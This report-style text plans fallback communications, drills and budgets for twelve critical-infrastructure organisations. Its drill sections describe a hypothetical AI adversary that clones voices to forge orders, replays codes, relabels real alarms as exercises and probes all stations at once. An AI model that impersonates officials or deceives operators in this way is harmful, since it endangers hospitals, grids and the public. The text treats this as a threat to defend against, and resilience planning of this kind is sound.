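In September, the U.S. Department of Energy invited electricity companies to test their backup channels on a date of their choice. The department's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026) estimates that the drill takes about 15 minutes, and no scenario is required. The department's participant guide, *2026 Resilient Communications Drill* (2026), suggests using at least two backup systems to reach at least two other offices. Participants record whom they failed to reach and why, and someone takes responsibility for each repair. Organisations can make the drill harder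 by ruling out the internet or giving staff no notice.

This link test is good and easy to copy, but the basic version is lenient. It allows email, and the guide's sample worksheet counts a Skype call, though Microsoft had closed the consumer version of Skype in May 2025. The department keeps the feedback confidential and will use it only to identify participation trends, so outsiders will not learn how many calls failed.

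### Has anyone practised against an AI adversary?

There seems to be no public record of an exercise on a working network in which an AI system cut off, overheard or imitated people on the channels they were using. The attacker in the 2025 GridEx was a nation state, and the scenario featured drones, military threats and a sporting event, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). ENISA's outline of Cyber Europe mentions no AI adversary. RAND's players faced AI agents, but only in a script.

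Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are privately working through the public and political revolt that might follow a catastrophic AI event. The executives think the most likely cause is a cyber attack that cuts off financial services, internet access, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that its teams discuss a range of scenarios but don't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. The planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi doesn't mention any test of how the companies would reach people during such an attack. They may have run one privately, but planners at other organisations can't count on that.

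### A year's programme for the twelve organisations

The programme below uses *controllers*, people who run a drill without taking part in it. Its intervals follow from the arithmetic above, and the rest is a suggestion.

| When | What happens | Who knows beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Short-wave roll call, at an hour chosen by dice | Operators know the day but not the hour |
| Every month | Link test of all 21 short-wave links and the satellite phones, with different operators each time | Operators |
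| January | Meeting to exchange codes and review unrepaired faults | Everyone |
| March | Decision drill: disconnect a data centre from the grid | Everyone |
| April and October | Full trial: 24 hours on batteries and generators, with the primary network off in the radio rooms | Everyone |
| June | Drill with no AI tools, starting at night | Controllers and the head of each organisation |
| July | Decision drill in which the desk goes silent and the grid control centre takes over | Everyone knows the date, but only controllers know about the silence |
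| September | Impostor drill over two weeks | Everyone knows the dates, but only controllers know which orders are false |

At three minutes a link, the monthly short-wave test takes 42 minutes on the busier of the two circuits.

#### The drill with no AI tools

At 2.40 on a June morning, a controller hands the desk's duty officer a card describing the drill scenario, in which a telecom operator cannot account for changes to its own equipment. The duty officer opens the fallback channel and calls the roll. At each organisation, the players put their phones and laptops in a box and work for four hours with only the radio, paper, pencils and a clock. A separate crew does the real work with its normal tools, so the drill doesn't slow down a hospital or a control room.

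The rules for the July drill are a useful model. EPA (2026) asked utilities to work with little or no use of remote SCADA access, cloud services, email or internet telephony. The twelve would also ban AI systems that summarise, translate, transcribe, search or draft, including those built into other software.

Controllers write down each time a player asks for a banned tool. If the hospital needs its planning software to work out how long its fuel will last, it also needs a printed table. If nobody at the desk can turn eleven reports into one order without an AI summary, the desk needs a form and more practice. Planners are unlikely to find these gaps by asking people, who often forget which of their tools use AI.

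An unannounced drill tests the night shift and batteries at whatever charge they have, rather than the best operators and freshly charged batteries. The heads of the organisations still know the date in advance so that they can refuse a dangerous one, such as the night of a hospital move.

#### The impostor drill

Over two weeks in September, each of the other eleven organisations receives twelve exercise orders from the desk, six genuine and six forged. Every order, true or false, starts with the word "exercise", and players respond by turning over a card marked "stopped" or "reconnected", never by touching a real switch. The forgeries might include:

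- an order in the cloned voice of the head of the desk, who has agreed to it in writing, with no code
- a genuine order that someone recorded and played again with its used code
- a flustered "deputy" who has left the code list at home
- a correct code with one word of the order changed, to test the message tags
- an announcement that the drill is over and everyone should go back to email.

The genuine orders in a drill should include some that sound suspicious, such as one from a new deputy who has a heavy cold but gives the correct code. Otherwise a station could get a perfect score by refusing every order that sounds suspicious, without checking the code.

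If all eleven organisations refuse all 66 forgeries, their average acceptance rate is probably below 4.4 per cent. For any single organisation, six refusals are consistent with a rate as high as 39 per cent, so the hospital can't conclude much from its own score. Players also know to expect impostors, so they will be more careful than on an ordinary night. A human impostor can approach only one or two stations at a time, whereas AI agents might try all eleven at once and learn from each refusal.

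The drill should use its own code lists. Using the real ones would waste codes and give any listener samples to study.

### What to record

"The drill was successful" is useless to next year's planner. The controllers need figures, and the targets here are examples:

| Measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time from the trigger to a complete roll call | 30 minutes, at any hour |
| Slowest order to stop an AI system, including confirmation | 10 minutes |
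| Orders that arrived with a changed meaning | None |
| Forged orders accepted | None |
| Genuine orders refused | Fewer than one in ten |
| Requests for a banned tool or the primary network | Fewer than last year |
| Faults from the previous drill that nobody has repaired | None |

The slowest order matters more than the average. If six orders take 6, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 21 minutes, their average of 9.5 minutes is within a 10-minute limit, but one data centre ran its suspect system for 11 minutes too long.

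Controllers should also record the test conditions, including who was on duty, how much notice they had, the weather, and whether the primary network was really off. Short-wave results from noon, for instance, are a poor guide to performance at midnight because the ionosphere changes.

### Signs of a drill staged to succeed

Organisers rarely set out to deceive anyone, but they have guests to impress and a schedule to keep. An outsider judging a drill should be suspicious if:

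- the same skilled operator appears in every test
- engineers checked all the equipment the day before
- someone used a mobile phone to tell a station which frequency to try
- the exercise ended once people could hear each other, before anyone had to make a decision
- the report contains no times and no failures
- the same fault appears year after year with a new promise to fix it.

Unrecorded retries are harder to spot. If a link works 70 per cent of the time, and the operator can try up to three times but records only the final result, the link will pass 97 per cent of its tests. The log should therefore include every attempt.

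Some drills succeed because the organisers left out the difficult failure, as Facebook's did before its 2021 outage. The twelve could ask someone who didn't write the plan, perhaps an engineer from another organisation, to choose one failure for each July's drill.

### The harm drills can do

People can mistake a drill for the real thing. In January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency thought a drill message was real and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The recorded drill message began with "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also included the words "this is not a drill". The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. The broadcaster in the twelve-organisation example should therefore practise with its transmitter disconnected, and no script should contain a phrase that contradicts the exercise label.

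Mistaking a real alarm for part of a drill is just as dangerous as mistaking a drill for a real emergency. AI agents on the circuit during a drill could label their own messages "exercise" or tell stations that a real alarm was part of the practice. Each drill order therefore needs a code from the exercise list. Anyone who sees a real emergency can stop the drill with an agreed phrase and no code, because a false stop only wastes a morning. Restarting the drill requires a code.

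Eavesdroppers can also learn from drills. Someone listening to the July drill could learn who belongs to the network, how long the hospital takes to answer and which station relays when the desk goes silent. Encryption hides the words but not the times and places of transmission. The twelve can meet in one room to rehearse the most sensitive steps, such as what each organisation does when it hears nothing, and transmit only ordinary traffic.

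A test can leave equipment in worse shape than before. A battery may be flat, a switch may still be in its test position, or a visiting engineer may have taken home the only printed contact sheet. A short link test after each full trial would catch most of these problems. Frequent night drills also tire people. Staff who expect blame for a failed test will learn to record it as a pass. Controllers can make this less tempting by logging each fault against equipment or a procedure and leaving out the operator's name.

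## What the channels cost and who pays

The twelve organisations would probably spend more on staff time than on equipment for a fallback network. A radio lasts for years, but operators have to practise with it, and somebody has to replace the codes and correct the contact sheets. Separation also slows ordinary work. An engineer can't update an offline laptop from her desk, so she has to take a disk to it.

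### A budget for the twelve organisations

The quantities below follow the earlier plan for the twelve. The prices are assumed round figures in US dollars, which a planner should replace with suppliers' quotes.

| Purchase | Assumed quantity and price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short-wave stations, with aerial, encryption, batteries and installation | 14 at $15,000 | $210,000 |
| Connections to the grid operator's telephone network | 4 at $15,000 | $60,000 |
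| Satellite phones with outdoor aerials | 18 at $2,000 | $36,000 |
| Handheld radios | 72 at $500 | $36,000 |
| Offline computers, printers and safes | 12 sets at $3,000 | $36,000 |
| Total | | $378,000 |

There are 14 short-wave stations because the desk and the grid control centre each need two, one for each circuit. The budget assumes that every site already has a generator. Buying one for every radio room at $7,000 each would add $12,000 a year over seven years.

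| Yearly cost | Basis (assumed) | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $378,000 spread over seven years | $54,000 |
| Satellite subscriptions | 18 at $900 | $16,200 |
| Radio licences | 12 at $400 | $4,800 |
| Batteries, spares and repairs | 10% of the purchase price | $37,800 |
| Tests and drills | 1,524 staff hours | $114,300 |
| Planning and controlling the drills | 300 staff hours | $22,500 |
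| Codes, contact sheets and the January meeting | 336 staff hours | $25,200 |
| Slower work because of separation | 2 hours a month at each organisation | $21,600 |
| Total | | $296,400 |

The hours for tests and drills come from the year's programme, with one operator on duty at each organisation during the full trials and four players at each in the March, June and July drills. The hourly rate of $75 comes from PJM's *Schedule 6A Black Start Service* (2025), which allows that amount for training black-start crews. The schedule is the part of the grid operator's tariff that sets what black-start generators earn. FERC (2024) uses a similar figure, $79.31, for an electrical engineer. If the twelve organisations had to pay $150 an hour for cover on night shifts, the total would rise to $480,000.

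The budget averages about $25,000 a year for each organisation. The first year is harder because the group has to find $620,400 in cash up front.

Governments spend far more on national emergency networks. In 2012, the US Congress provided up to $7 billion to start FirstNet, a mobile broadband network for emergency services. Britain's National Audit Office reported in 2019 that the country's equivalent, the Emergency Services Network, would cost £9.3 billion up to 2037, £3.1 billion more than planned. Most of that money buys coverage for very large numbers of police, fire and ambulance crews. The twelve can manage on a tiny fraction of it because they only need to connect a dozen rooms. Both national networks also rely on commercial carriers' masts, so an intruder inside a carrier's systems could affect them.

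### How grid operators pay for readiness

A black-start generator may go decades without restarting a grid. Grid operators therefore pay its owner to keep it ready, since an owner paid only for restarts would have little reason to maintain it.

In PJM's region, black-start charges came to $50.9 million in 2025, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), the work of the region's independent market monitor. That was $22.9 million less than in 2024. For an owner that isn't claiming back the cost of new equipment, the yearly payment is

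(fixed payment + maintenance + training + fuel storage) × (1 + incentive)

PJM calculates the fixed payment by multiplying a rate of $272.62 per megawatt per day by the generator's capacity, and then by 2 per cent for a gas turbine or usually 1 per cent for a hydroelectric unit. A 50-megawatt gas turbine would earn about $99,500 a year. Each plant also gets $3,750 for training (50 hours at $75). With the standard incentive of 10 per cent, the owner receives about $114,000, plus whatever it can claim for maintenance and fuel storage. The incentive is 20 per cent for generators with an assured fuel supply, which usually means they can run for at least 16 hours at full load.

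To keep receiving payments, an owner must have each generator pass a test every year, which is stricter than NERC's minimum of once every three years. After a failure, the crew has ten days to try again without penalty. If the second attempt fails, the owner loses its monthly payments from the first failure until the generator passes. An owner that hasn't fixed the fault within 90 days of the test's due date normally loses the contract and can forfeit up to a year's payments. But PJM lets the owner choose the time of the test, so a pass is weak evidence of how the generator would perform on an ordinary night.

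PJM recovers the cost every month from the companies that use its transmission lines, mostly in proportion to each company's use of the network in a given zone. These companies include the suppliers that sell electricity to homes and businesses, so the cost ends up in their customers' bills. Monitoring Analytics' slides, *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026), put the cost at 6 cents per megawatt-hour, or 0.1 per cent of the total wholesale cost of power.

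In Great Britain, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) buys a similar service. NESO's *BSUoS Forecast for Sep-26* puts the cost of restoration at £6.2 million a month from August 2026 to January 2027. NESO had earlier forecast £10.2 million a month for February to July, so the two forecasts total £98.4 million for the twelve months. Only final consumers of electricity have paid these costs since April 2023.

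| | PJM, 2025 | Great Britain, August 2026 to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $50.9 million | £37.2 million (forecast) |
| Per megawatt-hour | 6.3 cents | 27 pence |
| Household's yearly share | 63 cents, if it uses 10 megawatt-hours | 72 pence, if it uses 2.7 megawatt-hours |

The household figures are calculated by spreading the cost evenly over all electricity, which only roughly matches how PJM divides it. Even so, each year a household in either place pays less than the price of a cup of coffee for the ability to restart the grid.

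It is hard to tell whether the price is right because almost nobody sees the service in use. Owners recover the cost of new equipment in yearly instalments. Monitoring Analytics argues that PJM should have cut these instalments when US taxes fell in 2018, and that it has overpaid owners significantly ever since. FERC approved a settlement in September 2025 despite Monitoring Analytics' objection. PJM was concerned that the fixed payment might be too low, and asked FERC to revise the formula "to maintain the incentive" to provide the service (PJM, 2025). Both could be right, since their concerns are about different parts of the payment.

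In Britain, NESO does not publish the results of its regional tenders, because the service is confidential. The twelve would also have to decide how much to publish. A public list of who gets paid to keep a radio would show an intruder which sites matter, but without any figures, taxpayers couldn't tell whether they were paying too much. Publishing the total paid and the test results without the names would be a reasonable compromise.

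### What compliance costs

A government could require organisations to have fallback channels, as COM-001-3 does on the North American grid. The paperwork for that standard is cheap. FERC estimates that distribution companies and generator operators each spend four hours a year keeping evidence of their voice links, at a cost of $282.68 each, or about $375,000 for all 1,328 of them. FERC (2015) estimated $133.68 for the same four hours, so the whole increase comes from a higher hourly rate.

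At the newer figure of $282.68 each, the twelve would pay about $3,400 a year between them. This estimate covers only filing, so it understates the cost of an independent channel. It leaves out the telephones, the subscriptions and the time spent on monthly tests. It also includes only the two groups that do not need an alternative link.

### The break-even probability

If a fallback network costs C a year, would save S in a single emergency, and has a chance r of working when people need it, it pays for itself when the yearly probability of that emergency is above

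C / (S × r)

If a channel costs $300,000 a year, always works and would save $250 million in an emergency, it breaks even when the annual probability of an emergency is 0.12 per cent, or one in about 830 years. If an emergency costs a region $500 million a day, better communication would save $250 million by ending it twelve hours sooner.

| Assumptions | Break-even probability per year | One emergency in |
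|---|---|---|
| $300,000 a year, saves $250 million, always works | 0.12% | 833 years |
| The same, but saves $1 billion | 0.03% | 3,333 years |
| The same as the first row, but costs $480,000 | 0.19% | 521 years |
| The same as the first row, but works half the time | 0.24% | 417 years |
| The same as the first row, but saves $25 million | 1.2% | 83 years |
| Costs $480,000, saves $25 million and works half the time | 3.8% | 26 years |

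The cost matters least here because a planner can estimate it to within a factor of two, while the estimate of the saving, S, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The accounts of the Iberian blackout and the Rogers outage don't quantify the delay from failed communications, so there is no good case from which to estimate S. Someone who wants the radios can always assume a disaster big enough to justify them, or almost any other precaution. The calculation is more useful for ruling precautions out. If a planner can't describe an emergency in which the channels would save even $2.5 million, the channels would have to be needed at least about once every eight years to pay for themselves.

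The probability of the AI emergency is no easier to estimate, because Amodei and sceptics such as Tait disagree widely about it. A planner who agrees with Tait would put it close to zero and would have to justify the radios on other grounds.

### Would the money do more for the primary network?

A security manager at one of the twelve might well object that the same $300,000 a year could pay for stronger logins, faster software fixes and better monitoring on the network everyone uses every day, and that preventing an intrusion is better than coping with one.

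This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on the organisation. If the fallback network would avoid a quarter of the losses from a successful attack, the money is better spent on the primary network when it would cut the chance of a successful attack by more than a quarter. An extra $25,000 a year would hardly reduce the risk for a telecom operator with a large security team. The same amount might halve the risk for a water utility whose staff still share one password, so the utility should fix its passwords before buying the radio.

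Better security on the twelve's own networks also can't stop an intruder inside a satellite company or a foreign carrier, or keep the telephones working if the authorities deliberately shut the network down. It can't prevent mistakes like the one Rogers's own engineers made, which took down the company's network.

The usual reply is that fallback channels also help in storms, outages and ordinary cyberattacks. Suppose the channels save $600,000 in a storm or telecom failure that comes once every five years, and $400,000 in an ordinary cyberattack that hits one of the twelve once every four years. On these invented figures, they save an average of $120,000 and $100,000 a year. Protection against the AI emergency then has to justify only $80,000 of the $300,000, and the break-even probability drops from 0.12 to 0.03 per cent.

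But in a storm, satellite phones alone might deliver most of the benefit, and in this budget they cost only about $25,000 a year before staff time. The encrypted short-wave stations and the impostor drill add little in a storm. Most of the budget is therefore justified only if it helps in emergencies where satellite phones fail or nobody can trust them, and for that part the break-even probability goes back to about 0.11 per cent. It makes sense to buy in stages, starting with whatever would be worth having even if no AI agent ever attacked.

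### Why single firms buy too little, and who should pay

If the yearly probability of the $250 million emergency is 0.2 per cent, the network is worth $500,000 a year to the whole region, well above its cost. A data-centre operator that would bear 2 per cent of the losses gains only $10,000 a year from it, against a cost of $25,000. The operator would sensibly decline to pay, and so might each of the others, although together they would be better off with the network.

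Each organisation also has a reason to wait for the rest, because a radio is useless until somebody else has one. And a company can't lose more than it owns, so if a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, its managers have little financial reason to care how much further the damage spreads.

EPRI's proposed national system for grid control centres shows how awkward voluntary funding can be. EPRI asked each funder for $45,000 and needed at least eight funders, so the design phase alone would cost them at least $360,000 in total. The benefits EPRI lists include faster grid recovery and greater public safety, but most of that benefit would go to people who had paid nothing.

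Black start avoids the problem because nobody can opt out of the charge. If the twelve organisations served a region with two million electricity customers, a compulsory charge of 15 cents per customer a year would cover the whole budget. There is a fair argument for charging, rather than households, the AI developers and data centres whose systems create this risk, since they can afford it. A 40-megawatt data centre running all year would already pay about $22,000 for black start at PJM's average rate, which is close to one organisation's share of the fallback budget.

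A levy on developers also has drawbacks. Some of the developers whose systems could cause the emergency will be abroad, out of the tax authority's reach. Those that do pay may expect a say in how the desk works, even though the desk might have to order them to stop a system. The money should therefore go through a public body that the developers don't control.

The costs can reasonably be split. Each organisation can pay for its own handheld radios and batteries, which help it in everyday outages whatever the others do. A levy can pay for the short-wave network, the codes and the drills. The government would cover the desk, the hospital and the water utility, which did little to create the risk and have the least money to spare.

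Whoever pays should withhold money after a failed test, as PJM does. For example, the public body could pay each organisation $1,000 for every month its link passes, and nothing while a fault remains. It should choose some of the test dates itself. The penalty has to be small enough that operators aren't tempted to record a false pass.

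## How fallback channels stop working over time

A fallback network begins to decay as soon as it is installed. Batteries weaken, people change jobs, and suppliers rebuild the networks behind their services. *Erosion* is the gradual loss of a fallback channel's independence or usability while it still officially exists. It often happens without anyone making a decision about the channel, so the people who depend on it may not be told.

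### Batteries, fuel, lists and codes

A battery loses capacity with age even if nobody uses it. The short-wave battery described earlier lasts about 31 hours when new. If it loses 5 per cent of its remaining capacity each year, it will start failing a 24-hour trial after about five years, while still passing every short test. Before then, its run time will shrink from one full trial to the next, but people will notice only if they write down the hours.

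Fuel supplies are also easy to take for granted. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) examined gas-fuelled black-start generators in most of the United States. Of 79 organisations that answered, 42 per cent lacked firm contracts for fuel, its transport or both, so other customers could come first in a shortage. About half of the generators could also run on a second fuel, but few owners had tested a start on it. At least one generator has to start on gas before it can switch, so its second fuel can't help it start if the gas has already stopped.

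The owners mostly reach their fuel suppliers by landline and email, which NERC warns are prone to fail in a widespread blackout. Only one generator had a satellite link to its main supplier. Landlines were safer when the telephone exchange powered them, but it now powers fewer and fewer lines. A supplier's inability to explain how it would refill the tank during a blackout is an early sign of trouble, but most owners had never looked into how their suppliers would do this.

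Contact lists go out of date faster than batteries. If the contact sheet names two people at each of the twelve organisations, and 15 per cent of them leave their jobs each year, the chance that all 24 names are still right is 38 per cent after three months and 14 per cent after six. Contact lists were one of the weak points in the US Department of Energy's 2022 drill.

Authentication codes also expire. If a station misses the January exchange of new codes, its operators will answer challenges from last year's table, and staff at the desk will mistake a genuine colleague for an impostor. A monthly test can catch outdated codes and wrong numbers before an emergency, but this helps only if someone then corrects every copy of the list, not just the one in the radio room.

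### People leave and skills fade

Suppose each of the twelve trains two people, 15 per cent of them leave each year, and nobody trains replacements. After t years, the expected number of organisations with no trained person is

12 × (1 − 0.85ᵗ)²

After three years, 61 per cent of the trained people remain. The chance that both trained people have left a given organisation is 0.386 × 0.386, or about 15 per cent, so about two of the twelve organisations have no trained person left.

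| Years without replacements | Organisations with nobody, if each trained two | If each trained three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | Under 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 2.1 |

By the third year, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one organisation has no trained staff left. The formula treats departures as independent. If both trained colleagues in an organisation always left together, say in a reorganisation, an average of between four and five organisations would have no trained staff after three years. Training replacements every January would keep that average at about 0.3 or below.

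A fallback channel can be unstaffed for most of the week even when its rota is full. Two people who each work 40 hours cover less than half of the week's 168 hours, so an emergency will probably start when neither is working.

An early sign that a fallback channel may stop working is that the same operator's name appears beside every test in the log. Another is a vacant post, such as the manager's job in the US programme to modernise emergency broadcast stations.

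People who stay can lose their skills too, especially if software does the work for them. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients in the three months before it was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

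The study was not a randomised trial, so the two groups of patients may have differed, and critics pointed out that the doctors had more examinations to do after the AI arrived. Finding growths is also a very different skill from operating a radio. The most similar task at the response desk is the officer's job of turning eleven reports into one order, which an AI assistant probably does on ordinary days. If players ask for banned tools more often in each year's June drill, the officer's skill at this task is probably fading.

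### Quiet years and retiring generators

A channel that nobody has needed for ten years is easy to cut from a budget, because nothing visibly gets worse when the money stops. The freeze on the radio station KVPR's grant for its backup transmitter is one example. Sometimes nobody decides to make a cut, as when CISA let its contract for priority calls with regional carriers lapse. The early signs are usually small, such as a drill that organisers postpone once and then shorten, or a repair deferred to the next year's budget.

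In 2018, FERC staff, working with NERC, reported that several of the nine grid organisations they studied had fewer generators capable of a black start than ten years earlier, because of new regulations and the retirement of ageing plants that no longer made money. All nine had still verified that they had enough for their restoration plans.

The organisations had adapted in several ways. One organisation allowed generators in one transmission owner's area to restart the grid in another's. Another had two independent routes to the next power stations, with substitute generators for each. Most knew of self-starting generators outside their plans. One was in a weaker position because its plan had to bypass major areas of demand and restore them later, and it was looking for more generators. FERC's staff recommended checking whether generator owners earned enough to keep offering the service.

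The study team had sought out the nine volunteers partly for their competence, and the volunteers had done the verification themselves. The finding shows that capable organisations can lose equipment and still cope if somebody keeps revising the plan, but it can't show that the average grid operator does so.

Some of the generators counted on to restart a grid may also fail when needed. In South Australia's blackout of September 2016, a black-start generator failed to energise the next power station. NERC reports that during a severe winter storm in December 2022, more than 150 designated black-start generators in the eastern United States, with a capacity of about 19,000 megawatts, had outages. The grid stayed up and didn't need restarting. These figures suggest that the number of generators is a poor measure of readiness, though they don't refute the 2018 finding, which covered a different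 and much smaller group. Most of the affected generators burned gas, and two that share a pipeline could both stop if it freezes.

The replacement for a retired generator may also be less independent. The New York Power Authority plans to retire small gas plants in New York City, some of which can help restart the grid. It expects other resources to take over that role, including the Champlain Hudson Power Express, a new power line. NERC notes that this spreads the risk but depends on power being available at the far end of the line.

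### The end of the copper telephone network

BT will close its old telephone network in Britain on 31 January 2027. Jackson (2026) reports in *Openreach warn 1 million analogue UK phone lines* that about a million lines were still waiting to move at the end of October, down from 1.5 million in July. Roughly 300,000 business premises still used these lines, down from 350,000. At that pace, about 250,000 business premises would still be using them when the network closes.

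After the move from copper lines to broadband, customers usually plug the telephone into a router or an adapter. The telephone keeps its number and works much as before, but it now needs mains power in the building and a working internet connection. An office that kept a copper telephone in case its internet failed may find that both now depend on the same router. On the grading scale for independence, the telephone and internet connection could drop to Grade 0 as a pair without anyone at the office choosing a less independent channel.

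Many of the remaining analogue lines serve lift telephones, alarms and industrial equipment, and large organisations may have undocumented circuits. Openreach, BT's network business, will offer a temporary emergency service at a wholesale price of £35 a month. In September, Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*, reported that business lines would not get the same protection from disconnection as homes. His October report describes more lenient treatment for all the remaining lines. An organisation that still depends on an analogue line should assume that the harsher terms reported in September will apply.

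The United States has no single closing date. The FCC has instead made it easier for carriers to leave copper, and California is resisting:

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 March | The FCC adopts an order that cuts the paperwork for copper closures and overrides conflicting state rules |
| June | The FCC lets AT&T end copper voice service at more than 184,000 locations in California |
| September | The FCC pauses a similar plan from Verizon |
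| 20 November | The FCC overrides parts of California's rules in AT&T's favour |
| 24 November | AT&T has asked to end traditional telephone service at about 17,000 more locations, and Verizon's plan is still under review |
| 30 November | News emerges that California is suing the FCC |

*FCC Hits Pause on Verizon’s Copper Retirement Plan* (Hearn, 2026) covers the June and September decisions. *FCC Backs AT&T in Regulatory Battle with California over Aging Copper Networks* (Hearn, 2026), *AT&T Seeks to Retire Copper Lines* (Keith, 2026) and *California Sues FCC Over Copper Preemption Order* (Neenan, 2026) cover the later events. The lawsuit concerns 360 *wire centres*, the buildings where an area's copper lines meet.

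Cost is part of the case for closing copper lines. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) cites one company that spends about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. The FCC's March order, *Reducing Barriers to Network Improvements and Service Changes* (2026), adds that copper lines corrode, flood easily and attract thieves. Carriers made 11 emergency requests to end services in 2024, 19 in 2025 and seven in the first three months of 2026.

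On the other side, 28 Democratic members of Congress argued in July that AT&T's replacement for copper would fail in dead zones and during power cuts because it runs mainly on the company's mobile network, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Dems Oppose FCC Preempting Calif. Copper Rules* (2026). Both sides have a point. Copper's great advantage was that the exchange powered the line, but a planner who keeps relying on it may end up with a line that nobody maintains.

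American customers may also get little warning before copper lines close. The FCC no longer publishes notices of these closures or requires carriers to file them. Carriers still have to post planned changes publicly, for example on their websites, and directly warn the telephone and emergency-call companies that connect to them. The rules on network changes don't require carriers to tell end customers, although the FCC notes that they normally do. An alarm industry group objected that website notices would make important changes less visible. The FCC replied that the filing requirement existed to protect competition between carriers.

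A carrier that wants to end a service altogether still needs the FCC's permission, which it gets automatically on the 31st day after applying unless the FCC steps in. A month is barely long enough to choose a replacement, let alone install radios and train people. An early sign of a less obvious change is a letter offering a free "upgrade", or an engineer who wants to fit a new box beside the telephone.

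### Mergers and software updates

Two suppliers can merge without any change to the customer's equipment. Vodafone and Three, two of Britain's four mobile network companies, merged in May 2025 and are combining their networks. An organisation that gave its staff a SIM card from each, with one as a backup, now has a single supplier. A new company name on the bill is an early sign of such a merger, and maintenance announced for both services on the same night is a more serious one.

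AI features can arrive in a similar way. In September 2025, Microsoft announced that it would start automatically installing its Copilot AI app on Windows computers that have its office programs, unless administrators opted out. The European Economic Area was excluded. Shelby notes that AI often enters a firm inside a supplier's product or through a project team, without anyone adding it to the list of things the firm depends on.

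An ordinary update could add automatic transcription to a radio console or satellite phone app, and users would probably welcome it. Their conversations would then pass through a computer that the original dependency trace didn't cover, and perhaps through the same AI company that handles the office email. Early signs include new permissions, release notes that mention an "assistant", and an internet connection from a device that used to work without one.

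### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

Firms often name human oversight as their protection against an AI failure. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby argues that oversight protects a firm only if it has enough people to take over, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to stay ready. If the firm has closed the manual process or let it deteriorate, it can't replace the AI, and Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". Shelby therefore doesn't count a fallback as a control if the firm has documented it but not resourced it.

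One of his examples is a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a call centre that could take over. Because the assistant works well, managers are tempted to cut the call centre's staff, and eventually it becomes too small to handle the calls. This can happen without any document changing. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that monitor its payments with an AI model, then scraps the rules and has nothing to go back to.

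Shelby offers these as illustrations and does not count how often fallbacks fail. Better evidence comes from outside finance. The self-starting plants that failed in the Iberian blackout and the emergency generator that failed Transelec in Chile support his demand for practice and testing. The Polish study and the quick recovery in Ukraine, where crews could still work by hand, give some support to his point about competence.

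None of this shows how many people or how much practice would be enough. Shelby's conclusion is a little too absolute, since an untested plan with the right telephone numbers is better than no plan, but it works well as a rule for giving credit. In the break-even calculation for the twelve organisations, the chance that the channel works should come from trials, and it should not be set at 100 per cent if there have been none.

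### Owners, expiry dates and contracts

Each channel needs an owner who is named on the contact sheet and has the authority to spend money on repairs. A committee is a poor substitute because each member can assume that another has checked the batteries. The owner needs a deputy and a written handover because people change jobs.

Expiry dates make neglect visible. The twelve could use these, which are suggestions:

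| Item | Expires after | What renews it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact sheet | 3 months | A call to every number on it |
| Code lists | 1 year, or at once after a loss | The January exchange |
| Operator's training | 1 year | A drill in which that person operates the channel |
| Radio battery | 5 years, or after a failed 24-hour trial | A new battery |
| Stored diesel | 1 year | A laboratory test or fresh fuel |
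| Dependency trace | 1 year, or at once after a supplier's change | A new trace |

An expired item should count as a failed test until someone renews it. If the twelve receive monthly payments for working links, an out-of-date contact sheet costs money and gives its owner a reason to spend an hour updating it by phone.

The dependency trace needs repeating because dependencies change. If a supplier makes an important change once every two years on average, a yearly trace leaves the record wrong about 21 per cent of the time, by the same formula as for hidden faults. A trace every three months cuts this to 6 per cent. The first trace takes the most work, and later ones can start with a call to each supplier to ask what has changed.

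A contract can bring the news sooner. The FCC's order leaves notice terms in private contracts intact, so an American customer who wants a guaranteed warning of a network change should write one into the contract. Useful terms include:

- six months' notice before the supplier changes the bearer, the exchange or the power supply, even if the service will seem the same to users
- notice of a merger, a sale or a new subcontractor
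- notice before any AI system can read, route or administer the traffic, with a right to refuse it
- a right to leave without penalty after any of these changes.

A small water utility has little bargaining power with a national carrier, so the twelve utilities would do better to negotiate together. Even then, a contract that requires advance notice would only give them more time to prepare, and would not keep the copper network open.

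### How much to use the channel

Routine use is the best remedy for fading skill. If two operators take turns running a weekly roll call, each gets 26 turns a year, compared with six for a monthly test. They also notice a dead battery or a wrong frequency within days.

People who use a channel every week want it to be more convenient. They may ask to forward the satellite phone to a mobile, receive radio messages by email, or keep AI transcripts for the files. Each request is reasonable, but each connects the fallback to the network it is supposed to replace. SHARES already has working groups for radio email and telephone links. Frequent use also gives an eavesdropper more to study. If staff come to rely on the channel for daily work, it becomes a second primary network, and they will need another fallback.

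The skill gained from routine use is worth the risk if the tasks are dull and fixed. The twelve could use short-wave radio for the weekly roll call, and the data centres could use the grid operator's telephones to report planned changes in their electricity use. A courier could carry updated contact sheets once a month. The real emergency codes should stay in their envelopes, as they do during drills.

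The owner also needs the power to refuse new connections, however sensible each one sounds. Once a month, the owner can disconnect the office network during the radio roll call. If the radio stops working, someone has connected it to that network.
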